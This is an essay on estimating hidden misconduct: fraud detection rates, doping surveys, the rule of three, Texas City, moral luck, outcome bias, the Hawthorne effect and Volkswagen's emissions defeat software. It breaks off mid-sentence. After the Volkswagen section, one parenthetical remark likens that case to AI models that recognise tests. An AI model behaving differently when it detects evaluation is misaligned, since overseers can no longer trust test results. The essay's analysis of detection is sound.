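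The economists then used the identity to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large US companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with an interval of 7 to 14. Using the detection rate for securities lawsuits themselves, 0.47, would give about 7 per cent, but the economists thought that rate too high for the reason involving price-fixing. The frauds remain alleged because companies settle these lawsuits before a verdict, so nobody proves that the managers intended to mislead. For restatements, the same method implies that 41 per cent of companies misreport in a given year, though many of those errors may be trivial.

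Other researchers have reached higher estimates using different methods. In a survey of 169 finance directors of public companies, the answers implied that about 18 per cent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. In one statistical model of accounting manipulation, the estimated chance of detection is only 6 per cent.

We can apply Bayes' rule to the economists' figures. If 10 per cent of large companies are committing fraud and a third of those frauds come to light, then about 7 per cent of companies with clean records are committing fraud too. An investor who checks that a company has a clean record therefore reduces her risk of choosing a fraudulent one by less than a third.

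### Asking the athletes

Researchers can also find out about undetected misconduct by asking the people responsible. Those people have an obvious reason to lie, a problem survey researchers have worked on since the 1960s. Their best-known solution is randomised response, in which chance determines what a person is answering and only that person knows the result. In the original version, as *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes it, a hidden roll of a die can determine whether an athlete responds to the statement that he has doped or the statement that he never has. He then answers "true" or "not true".

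In 2011 the World Anti-Doping Agency, which publishes the international list of banned substances and methods, invited a group of researchers to develop surveys of this kind. The researchers tested them at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording of the main survey. It asked each athlete to think of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year (question A). Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months (question B).

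A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular athlete has doped, because the athlete may have been answering the question about a mother's birthday. But the researchers can still estimate the share of athletes who admit to doping. Suppose 900 athletes answer and 300 say yes. About a third of the 900, or 300 people, will have answered the birthday question, and about half of those, 150, will have said yes. The other 150 yeses came from the 600 who answered the doping question, so about 25 per cent of athletes admit to doping.

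Some evidence suggests that people are more honest under this protection. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of German elite athletes in which 0.2 per cent admitted doping when asked directly and 6.8 per cent when asked indirectly. *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which randomised response also performed better than direct questions on sensitive subjects.

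The birthday survey estimated doping at 43.6 per cent at the 2011 World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports that drug tests at the same events were positive in 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of cases, respectively.

The ratio of the two numbers doesn't show that testers caught about one doper in ninety at the World Championships, because the survey asked about a whole year, while a test finds only what is still in the athlete's body on the day. Other testers may also have caught some of these athletes' rivals earlier in the season. Laboratories set their tests to avoid accusing innocent athletes, which means missing some who doped. Even so, closing a gap of this size would take a very large error in the survey.

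### How far to trust the answers

There may have been a large error. The researchers also gave the athletes a second survey, from which Petróczi and her colleagues published doping estimates in 2022 of 21.2 per cent for the World Championships and 10.6 per cent for the Pan-Arab Games. This was a new analysis of different answers, although people sometimes describe it as a reanalysis of the first survey. At the World Championships, the same athletes answered both surveys.

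In the second method, the single sample count, the athlete reads five statements. Four are about a birthday, and each has an even chance of being true. The fifth is "I have knowingly violated anti-doping regulations by using a prohibited substance or method". The athlete reports only how many of the five are true, choosing from "0 or 5", "1", "2", "3" and "4". The first option combines 0 and 5 because an athlete who answered "5" would be admitting to doping.

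This design has a built-in check. An athlete who has not doped has a 1 in 16 chance of finding no true statements, and one who has doped has a 1 in 16 chance of finding five. So 6.25 per cent of athletes should choose "0 or 5" regardless of how many have doped. At the World Championships, nearly 13 per cent did. The counts were also too low overall. The four birthday statements alone should produce an average of two, but the athletes' average was about 1.8, and the first estimate of how many had doped was negative.

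Petróczi and colleagues had to guess what athletes who didn't follow the survey's instructions were doing, so they tried several models. For the World Championships, the best-fitting model assumed that some athletes had picked one of the three lowest answers at random. Under this model, 31.9 per cent of athletes did so and 21.2 per cent had doped, though the interval for doping runs from 9.7 to 32.7 per cent. For the Pan-Arab Games, the best-fitting model implied that nobody had doped. The researchers thought this unlikely and used the next best model, which gave an estimate of 10.6 per cent.

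Ulrich and colleagues, who had worked on the first survey, suggested instead that the athletes may have lost count because they had to keep the tally in their heads. If each true statement had some chance of being left out of the count, the same answers imply that at least 36.7 per cent had doped at the World Championships and 39.9 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games.

| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
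|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests (Chlebowska and colleagues) | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting statements, some athletes ignore instructions (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting statements, athletes lose count (Ulrich and colleagues) | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

The two models fit about equally well overall. The first is better for the World Championships and the second for the Pan-Arab Games. Ulrich's team also simulated 1,000 athletes, 55 per cent of whom doped. All of them missed a quarter of the true statements. When the team applied the Petróczi model to their answers, it fitted almost perfectly but gave a doping rate of 11.2 per cent. So a good fit is only weak evidence for the lower estimates.

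A better reason to doubt the counting method's estimates is its result for legal supplements. Both surveys at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar also asked about vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements. Other research suggests that around 70 per cent of elite athletes take supplements. The birthday question also gave 70 per cent, but the counting method, on the Petróczi model, gave 8.6 per cent. Something clearly went wrong with the counting, at least at those Games.

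Careless answers can also distort the results of the birthday question. An athlete who presses "yes" or "no" at random pushes the estimate towards 50 per cent, and it is a little suspicious that both estimates are close to 50. But if 20 per cent of the athletes at the World Championships had really doped, nearly four in five would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6 per cent. Random answers also cannot push an estimate past 50 per cent, so they do not explain the 57.1 per cent in Qatar, though confusion about which question to answer might.

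Petróczi's team also warn against assuming that the higher of two estimates must be more accurate because people hide misconduct. They point to an experiment, run at another time, that gave both surveys to the same athletes. The birthday-type question put doping at 55.4 per cent and the counting method put it at 12.8 per cent, although both put the use of legal hormone-boosting supplements at about 60 per cent. If the counting method works for legal supplements in one sample and fails badly in another, the supplement test cannot show which survey is right about doping.

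(The two camps are not disinterested. Petróczi was the lead author of the paper that introduced the counting method, and Ulrich's group has mostly used the other.)

### Later estimates

Later studies have mostly produced lower estimates than the 2011 figures. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions. It estimates that, among competitive athletes in samples drawn from several sports, 14.1 per cent had doped in the past year and 22.6 per cent at some time in their lives. By comparison, around 1 per cent of drug tests a year are positive. Many of the athletes in these studies competed nationally or locally, where there may be less to gain from doping than at a world championship, so the lower average does not refute the 2011 figures. The answers are also unreliable. Fewer than half of the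 studies checked whether respondents had followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of 28.8 per cent had not. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, advises sports bodies to treat all such numbers as "bounded indicators" instead of definitive rates.

*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an anonymous questionnaire sent to American athletes in the Olympic and Paralympic testing programme. Of the 1,398 athletes whose answers were used, between 6.5 and 9.2 per cent reported using something prohibited in the past year, depending on how one treats people who contradicted themselves. In 2021 the US Anti-Doping Agency sanctioned about 1 per cent of the athletes it tested.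 A good part of the reported use was cannabis around competitions, which is not what most people worry about when they think of doping. Only 2.9 per cent reported anything from the categories that athletes use mainly to cheat, but the survey had no randomiser to protect respondents, so it probably missed some of the dopers.

Estimates based on blood samples don't depend on athletes' honesty. Chlebowska and colleagues report two such estimates from abnormal blood values in international track and field, 18 per cent of athletes at a competition in 2011 and 15 per cent at one in 2013. These cover only blood doping, which raises how much oxygen the blood can carry, so the share of athletes using any banned method was presumably higher. An earlier analysis of 2,737 athletes gave an average of 14 per cent, though most of the samples came from endurance events. The figure for different groups, mainly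 nationalities, ranged from 1 to 48 per cent, so an average for elite athletes may not describe any particular team.

A lot of doping goes undetected, and nobody knows how much. Nearly all the estimates are at least three times the matching rate of positive tests or sanctions, but the estimates for the Pan-Arab Games differ by a factor of five.

Oddly, this makes little difference to what we can learn from an athlete's clean tests. Suppose that testing catches 1 per cent of all athletes in a year and that everyone it catches is guilty. If 14 per cent of athletes dope, then about 13 per cent of those with a clean year are doping. If 44 per cent dope, the figure is about 43 per cent. Either way, the typical clean year has moved the probability by about one percentage point. (An athlete whom testers visit every month has a much better record than this, and one whom they have never visited has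 no record at all.)

### When one group is watched more closely

People also use records to compare groups, and unequal scrutiny can mislead them even about which group is worse. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees in sales and 1,000 in engineering, and 20 per cent of each department pad their expense claims. Auditors catch 30 per cent of the padders in sales and 10 per cent of those in engineering, perhaps because sales claims are larger and get more attention. At the end of the year the firm has caught 60 offenders in sales and 20 in engineering. Anyone who compares the records will think the sales staff are three times as dishonest.

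The mistake gets worse when the firm judges individuals. Of the 980 engineers with clean records, 180 (18.4 per cent) are padders, compared with 140 (14.9 per cent) of the 940 clean sales staff. A manager who wants someone trustworthy to look after the petty cash should slightly prefer the clean salesman, because more people have checked him, but the sales department's reputation will incline her towards the engineer.

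The error will not correct itself. If the firm assigns next year's auditors in proportion to the offenders caught this year, it will send three to sales for every one it sends to engineering. If the chance of catching a padder rises in proportion to the number of auditors, the firm will again catch 60 in sales and 20 in engineering, and its policy will look justified every year.

Campbell's remark that crime rates often change because the police are doing something different applies to drug testing too. Chlebowska and colleagues give figures for drugs that act like the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) and increase the number of red blood cells. Laboratories ran nearly twice as many tests for these drugs in 2024 as in 2015, so the rise in positive samples from 46 to 149 does not show that doping tripled. The rate per thousand tests rose from about 1.3 to 2.2, and even that may be due to more sensitive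 methods or better choices about whom to test.

In the Andersen study, shareholders' lawsuits exposed securities fraud at about 2 per cent of large companies without Andersen as their auditor, but at only 0.5 per cent of small ones. Part of the reason for this fourfold gap is that lawyers are less interested in suing a company with little money to pay them. The economists estimated the chance of detection at 0.47 for large companies and 0.29 for small ones. Dividing the fraud rates by these figures shrinks the gap to about two and a half times. The small companies may really have been more honest, but much of their apparent advantage came from lawyers having less reason to sue them.

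A low count of offenders can have two opposite causes. Davoren and colleagues point out that a testing programme would catch nobody if it deterred every athlete from doping, or if it could not detect anything. The count depends on both the amount of misconduct and the chance of detecting it, so the count alone is not enough to separate them. The firm in the example could separate them by drawing the same number of claims at random from each department and checking them equally hard. It would then catch padders at the same rate in sales and engineering, and the difference between the two departments would disappear.

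## If nothing went wrong, was the conduct good?

A refinery operator skips a safety check and no accident follows. If his colleagues saw him skip it, he can't claim a clean record, but he can say that he did no harm. This defence is weak when accidents are rare, because most careless acts then harm nobody, but people often accept it.

Suppose a careful operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident on any shift, and a careless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The careless operator is ten times as dangerous, but on average 999 in every 1,000 of his shifts still pass without an accident. Suppose also that half of all operators are careless. If a manager knows only that an operator has worked 300 shifts without an accident, Bayes' rule gives a 43 per cent chance that the operator is careless.

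### What a run without accidents can rule out

We can also ask how dangerous the work could be, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Let *p* be the chance of an accident on a single shift, and assume that it is the same on every shift and that shifts don't affect each other. The chance of *n* shifts without an accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally ask how high *p* could be before this chance drops below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

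*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues stated the rule for *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

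After 300 uneventful shifts, the upper limit on the accident risk is 1 per cent a shift. Operators running that risk would average three accidents in 300 shifts, but about one in twenty would have none. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for ten uneventful years, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent a year. So ten years without an explosion are not enough, on their own, for a plant manager to rule out a one in four chance of an explosion next year.

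Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the risk can also lead to bad decisions. If surgeons elsewhere have had one death in 5,000 operations of the same kind, a surgeon with 300 uneventful operations should not tell her patients that their risk is 1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that we should combine the record with whatever else we know, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism also builds up when people combine several limits. Suppose each of a plant's ten units has run for the same 300 shifts without an accident. Adding their 1 per cent limits gives 10 per cent a shift for the plant, but the plant as a whole has also had 300 uneventful shifts, so its limit is only 1 per cent.

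The calculation assumes the risk stays the same, but pipes corrode and experienced staff leave. It also assumes we are counting the right kind of accident.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes high-octane petrol ingredients. According to a US Department of Energy safety advisory (2007), operators accidentally overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid filled a drum that vented into the open air. Liquid and vapour spewed onto the ground and exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or around temporary trailers that stood too close to the unit, and more than 170 others were injured. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, reported that two alarms and a level transmitter that could have warned the operators had not worked properly in the hours before the explosion.

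At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. Former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired it. One member, who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, summarised the panel's findings for a committee of Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2007). BP had concentrated on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. It took this as a sign that its refining processes were acceptably safe too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". BP also had figures relevant to the risk of a major accident, but it apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. Other companies relied on injury rates to judge process safety as well.

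Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which tend to hurt one person at a time. Explosions have different causes, such as corrosion, excessive pressure and broken alarms, so handrails and better boots can prevent falls without making an explosion less likely. Explosions are also too rare for a yearly count to track the risk. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of an explosion. If a safety campaign halves the injuries while poor maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion, then in 98 years out of 100 the refinery will report half as many injuries and no explosion.

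The panel's findings explain why BP's managers felt safe, but they don't prove that a better measure would have prevented the explosion. Under its charter, the panel was not to duplicate the Board's search for the causes. Texas City had also already had two fatal incidents in 2004. The Board's investigators found that the unit that exploded had a history of abnormal startups and vapour releases, and they thought BP executives had known about safety problems at the refinery. So the managers had bad outcomes to learn from, and would have learned more if they had paid less attention to the injury rate.

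The panel recommended that BP use both "leading" and "lagging" indicators. Lagging indicators, such as the number of leaks, get worse only after something has gone wrong, while leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, can get worse before anyone is hurt.

### How deviations come to seem normal

The Baker panel also warned that a long time without an accident can make people complacent. They come to accept hazards and departures from procedure, and rely on how they did the job last time. "People can forget to be afraid," it wrote. The panel found that staff tolerated serious deviations from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries, including those that had not had a disaster.

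The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 with seven astronauts on board. A failed rubber seal in one of the booster rockets caused the accident. Engineers had found damage to these seals after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, decided the joint had enough margin to cope with it, and approved more flights. The shuttle kept coming back, so they began to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures while their idea of an acceptable risk shifted in small steps, and that they had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

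The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the disaster. By the formula above, 24 successes are compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per flight.

Vaughan's engineers had damaged seals to examine. Often a deviation leaves no visible damage, and people treat each harmless one as a test that the system has passed. But if skipping a check causes an accident once in 500 times, someone who skips it 100 times still has an 82 per cent chance of never causing one. He has learned very little about the danger, but he feels safer than when he started, and new staff learn the job by watching him.

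Some rules are too cautious, and people who ignore them may be right that the risk is small, but a few occasions when nothing happened can't show it. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, they would have to skip the check about 3,000 times without an accident, so it would be better to estimate the risk another way.

### Two reckless drivers

When we don't know how risky an act was, a harmless outcome is at least weak evidence that it was safe. But sometimes we already know the risk. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and swerve onto the pavement at the same speed. One finds the pavement empty, and the other hits and kills a child. The two drivers were equally reckless, but most of us would blame the one who killed the child far more, and the law would punish him more severely.

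In *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Bernard Williams's paper of the same name, Nagel uses drivers like these to raise a problem. It seems unfair to judge people morally for things they can't control. Kant thought a good will that achieved nothing would still "sparkle like a jewel", and he would presumably have said that a bad will is just as bad when it fails. Neither driver controlled whether a child was on the pavement. If it's right to judge them differently anyway, they are subject to what Nagel and Williams called moral luck.

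Nagel argues that the difference can't be dismissed as an emotional reaction to a death, because we can often say in advance how our verdict will depend on the result. Someone who has left a baby in the bath with the tap running knows, as he runs upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. But Nagel also thinks it seems irrational to hold people responsible for what was due to luck.

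Judging people only by their intentions would not get rid of luck, because luck affects the situations we face and the kind of people we are, as well as how our acts turn out. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if he had moved to Argentina before the Nazis came to power. Nagel concludes that if we discount everything outside a person's control, nothing will be left to judge, and that in a sense the problem has no solution.

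The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Williams thought a kind of value immune to luck would offer "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness". Someone could be richer or faster than you through luck, but not morally better. Williams doubted that we can have this comfort. His example was the painter Gauguin, who left his family to paint and whose feelings about that decision would depend on whether he turned out to have the talent. Nagel objects that this shows only that Gauguin's most basic feelings about his life may not be moral ones.

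Much of the puzzle about the two drivers goes away if we separate the question of whether they acted wrongly from other questions about them. Both drove drunk along a street where people might be walking. If that was wrong for one, it was wrong for the other, even though one of them found the pavement empty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between how many things a person is responsible for and how blameworthy he is. On Zimmerman's view, the driver who killed the child is responsible for more, because he caused a death, but both drivers are equally blameworthy.

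Compensation depends on what happened. The driver who killed the child owes her family something, and the other driver does not. Williams noticed that even a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and may want to make amends. He called this feeling agent-regret. Susan Wolf, who discusses a slightly negligent lorry driver in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, thinks there is a virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of our actions, even beyond what justice requires. We may therefore expect more remorse from the driver who killed the child, and confuse this with thinking him more to blame.

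Critics reply that we are not confused and really do judge him more blameworthy. Experiments by Kneer and Machery, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that this judgement is less firm than it looks. People who compared two agents whose cases differed only in outcome tended to blame them equally. People who read about only one agent blamed him more if he had caused more harm, but almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. They seem to have used the harm as evidence of carelessness.

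This dispute matters little for judging the driver who got home safely. Nagel would blame him less than the driver who killed a child, but does not say he did nothing wrong.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Using harm as evidence of carelessness is reasonable if the decision-maker knew things that we don't. If a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon may have missed a warning sign. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) examined whether people still judge decisions by their outcomes when they have all the information the decision-maker had.

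In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

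The students may have suspected that the physicians knew more than the description revealed. So in another experiment, 40 people judged simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the safe $200, their rating depended on how the gamble would have turned out. It was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

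People also used outcomes to decide whom to trust. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate would choose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a losing black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a winning red card. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let him choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. When he lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

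Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found some evidence for this, but not enough to explain the whole effect. Some people seemed to believe that luck is a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publishing their study plan. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The sample was much larger than the original 20, but the study covered only one scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure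 lowered them.

People in the replication also rated whether the outcome should count, and their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said that it should not count, and they showed the bias as well. If most people think that a good decision is partly one that turns out well, we need an argument that they are mistaken to justify calling the effect a bias.

### Actual and expected consequences

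Consequentialists, who hold that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences, might side with the majority. On one version of their view, which G. E. Moore defended in *Ethics* (1912), only the actual consequences matter. The drunk driver who got home safely and saved a taxi fare may then have acted rightly, while the physician whose patient died acted wrongly. This version has a sensible basis, since we object to drunk driving because people get hurt.

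But Moore thought that someone who chooses carefully and has bad luck, like the nurse whose drug bottle had the wrong label, can do wrong without deserving blame. A consequentialist can also blame the lucky drunk driver, because blaming people like him makes the roads safer. So even if only actual results make acts right or wrong, the driver can't escape blame by pointing out that he hit nobody.

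Other consequentialists judge conduct by the consequences one could reasonably expect, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The man with chest pain could expect ten more years of life without the operation. With it, he had a 92 per cent chance of fifteen years and an 8 per cent chance of none, which averages 13.8 years, and he could also expect less pain. If he cared only about these things, having the operation was a good decision even if he died. The drunk driver risked somebody's life to save a taxi fare, which was a bad decision even if he got home without hurting anyone.

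The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a well-known argument for this version in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. She knows that one of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She also knows that drug A will not have the best actual result, so if only actual results count, she knows that giving it is wrong. Yet she should plainly give it, and trying B or C would be reckless even if she happened to pick the cure.

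Someone can sincerely expect no harm and still act badly. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe but talks himself out of his doubts, partly by remembering how many voyages it has survived, and sends it to sea with a clear conscience. Clifford thought the shipowner had no right to believe the ship was safe, and would be just as guilty if it arrived safely as if it sank. A refinery manager who takes comfort from ten years without an accident while inspections are overdue is in much the same position.

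Results still matter in several ways. We need to know the actual harm to decide who owes compensation. We also learn the odds from past results, since we know that an operation kills 8 per cent of patients only if somebody has counted the deaths. If people have done something 100,000 times without harm, the upper limit on the risk is about 3 in 100,000, which is a good reason to think it safe even if it breaks a rule. If a surgeon's patients die much more often than similar patients elsewhere, she needs to explain why. But if we already know the odds, one drunk driver's safe arrival gives us no reason to think better of his decision to drive.

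## Do people act the same when nobody is watching?

A hospital can find out whether its nurses clean their hands by sending someone to the ward to watch, instead of waiting for complaints or infections. The observer sees the conduct itself, but only in nurses who know she is there. If they clean their hands more often in front of her, her observations will overstate how often they usually do it.

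Suppose nurses clean their hands on 78 per cent of the occasions that call for it when an inspector is on the ward, and on 55 per cent when she isn't. If she is there for 1 per cent of their work, the true rate is 0.01 × 78 + 0.99 × 55 = 55.2 per cent. After recording 100 occasions, she can expect to report about 78 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 points either way. Recording 10,000 occasions would cut the margin to less than 1 point, but her estimate would still be about 23 points too high because the nurses clean their hands more often when she is there.

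If the inspector stayed on the ward permanently, 78 per cent would be the true rate, because her presence would have changed what the nurses do. The rate could fall again if she left.

### Clean hands

Researchers call this change in behaviour the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where investigators studied workers' output in the 1920s and 1930s. Hand hygiene is well suited to measuring the effect because hospital staff have many chances a day to clean their hands.

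Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compared open and secret observation at a large teaching hospital in Taiwan. They trained 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 secret ones, mostly medical students on placement. The students used a code to memorise what they saw and wrote it down later. Over 15 months the two groups recorded 31,522 occasions on which someone should have cleaned their hands. The researchers then paired 3,047 of the openly observed occasions with secretly observed ones, matching them for department, occupation, location and time of day.

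| Compliance | Open observation | Secret observation | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Nurses slipped more than physicians when they didn't know they were being watched, so the hospital could not compare its staff fairly by subtracting 24 points from everyone's official figures. Open observers would have concluded that nurses were much better than physicians at cleaning their hands, while secret observers saw almost no difference. The hospital had started training medical students as observers after finding that its doctors had the lowest compliance of all its staff, but that finding may partly reflect which staff respond most to being watched.

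The comparison has some weaknesses. The students earned $0.30 for each occasion they reported, so they had a reason to watch at busy times, when people skip hand-washing more often, which would exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, a doctor may wash his hands more often with a student beside him, even if he doesn't know the student is counting. For this reason, Wu and colleagues suspect that secret observation reduces the Hawthorne effect but doesn't eliminate it, and they point out that studies using electronic counters have often found larger gaps.

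One of these later studies, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022), took place in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The researchers fitted two rooms with counters on the handrub dispensers and an infrared camera that detected when staff touched a patient or the equipment. Two physicians also came in to observe for up to 15 minutes a day. The electronic system recorded compliance of 70.6 per cent while one of them was present, and 40.3 per cent, over more than 26,000 occasions, when neither was there.

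The same instrument produced both numbers, so the gap can't be due to one group of observers being stricter than another. The physicians also never announced what they were doing. They wore their uniforms, told anyone who asked that they were looking for problems to correct, and believed that the staff never found out about the hand-hygiene checks. Apparently a colleague's presence was enough to affect what the staff did. Still, the study covered only two rooms, during the pandemic, and its equipment often broke down. The 15-minute visits may also have fallen at easier times than the rest of the day. And the staff could see a warning light that flashed red when someone approached the bed with uncleaned hands, so even the 40 per cent may be higher than it would have been without monitoring.

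*Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* (Glowicz, Landon and colleagues, 2023), the 2022 guidance from American infection-control bodies, advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care. It still recommends open observation for other purposes, such as checking technique or correcting lapses on the spot while someone inserts a tube into a large vein. For these purposes, it helps that people behave better when watched.

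Hospitals still use human observers to check hand hygiene, partly because each alternative misses something. Dispenser counters don't show whether someone rubbed the whole hand, and staff may recognise a secret observer. Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) reported in *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* that experts still widely regard trained human observers as the "gold standard", because only they can monitor all five of the moments at which the World Health Organization tells staff to clean their hands. They also called the Hawthorne effect a significant bias and listed ways of measuring it among the gaps in research. They mentioned unpublished data suggesting that staff may get used to observers after the third visit. If so, repeated observation could reduce the bias.

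### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A nurse who sees an inspector may wash her hands without thinking, whereas Volkswagen's engineers planned how their cars would behave during a test.

American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens. In the laboratory, both met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

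The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. The Californian regulators then tested an updated car by repeating one part of the standard test over and over, a pattern its software was not designed to detect, and its emissions rose. In September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its new models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

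The Environmental Protection Agency described the method in its notice of violation that month. Software in about 480,000 cars sold in the United States used the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether the car was being tested. During a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software turned them down, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

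The regulators could have run the standard test on every one of those cars and found nothing wrong. They learned the truth only because somebody measured emissions under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. (Developers of AI models that can recognise tests have a similar problem.)

A company can also fit a product to a test without secret software. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that a small sample of new European diesels, from several manufacturers, emitted on average about seven times their limit on the road. If engineers know that a test involves gentle acceleration in a warm room, they can design a car to meet the limit in those conditions and pay little attention to its emissions on a motorway in winter. Some of this was legal at the time, or at least hard to prosecute, but buyers could still learn little from the test result about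 what their car emitted on the road.

### Rolling a die in private

The evidence so far seems to support Glaucon, who thought that anyone with the ring of Gyges would steal. But he also predicted that people would take whatever they could get, which experimenters have tested on a small scale.

In *Lies in disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked students in Zurich to fill in a questionnaire and roll a die to determine their payment for it. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students rolled out of the experimenters' sight and typed in the result. Only the first roll counted, but they could roll again as often as they liked, so the die left on the desk would not reveal the first roll. A student who rolled a 6 could therefore claim 5 francs without anyone being able to prove the lie.

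The experimenters could still estimate how much lying there was, because they knew that if all 389 students were honest, about one in six would report each number. Only 6.4 per cent reported the roll that paid nothing, and 35 per cent reported the one that paid 5 francs.

From these figures Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi worked out rough limits on two types of people:

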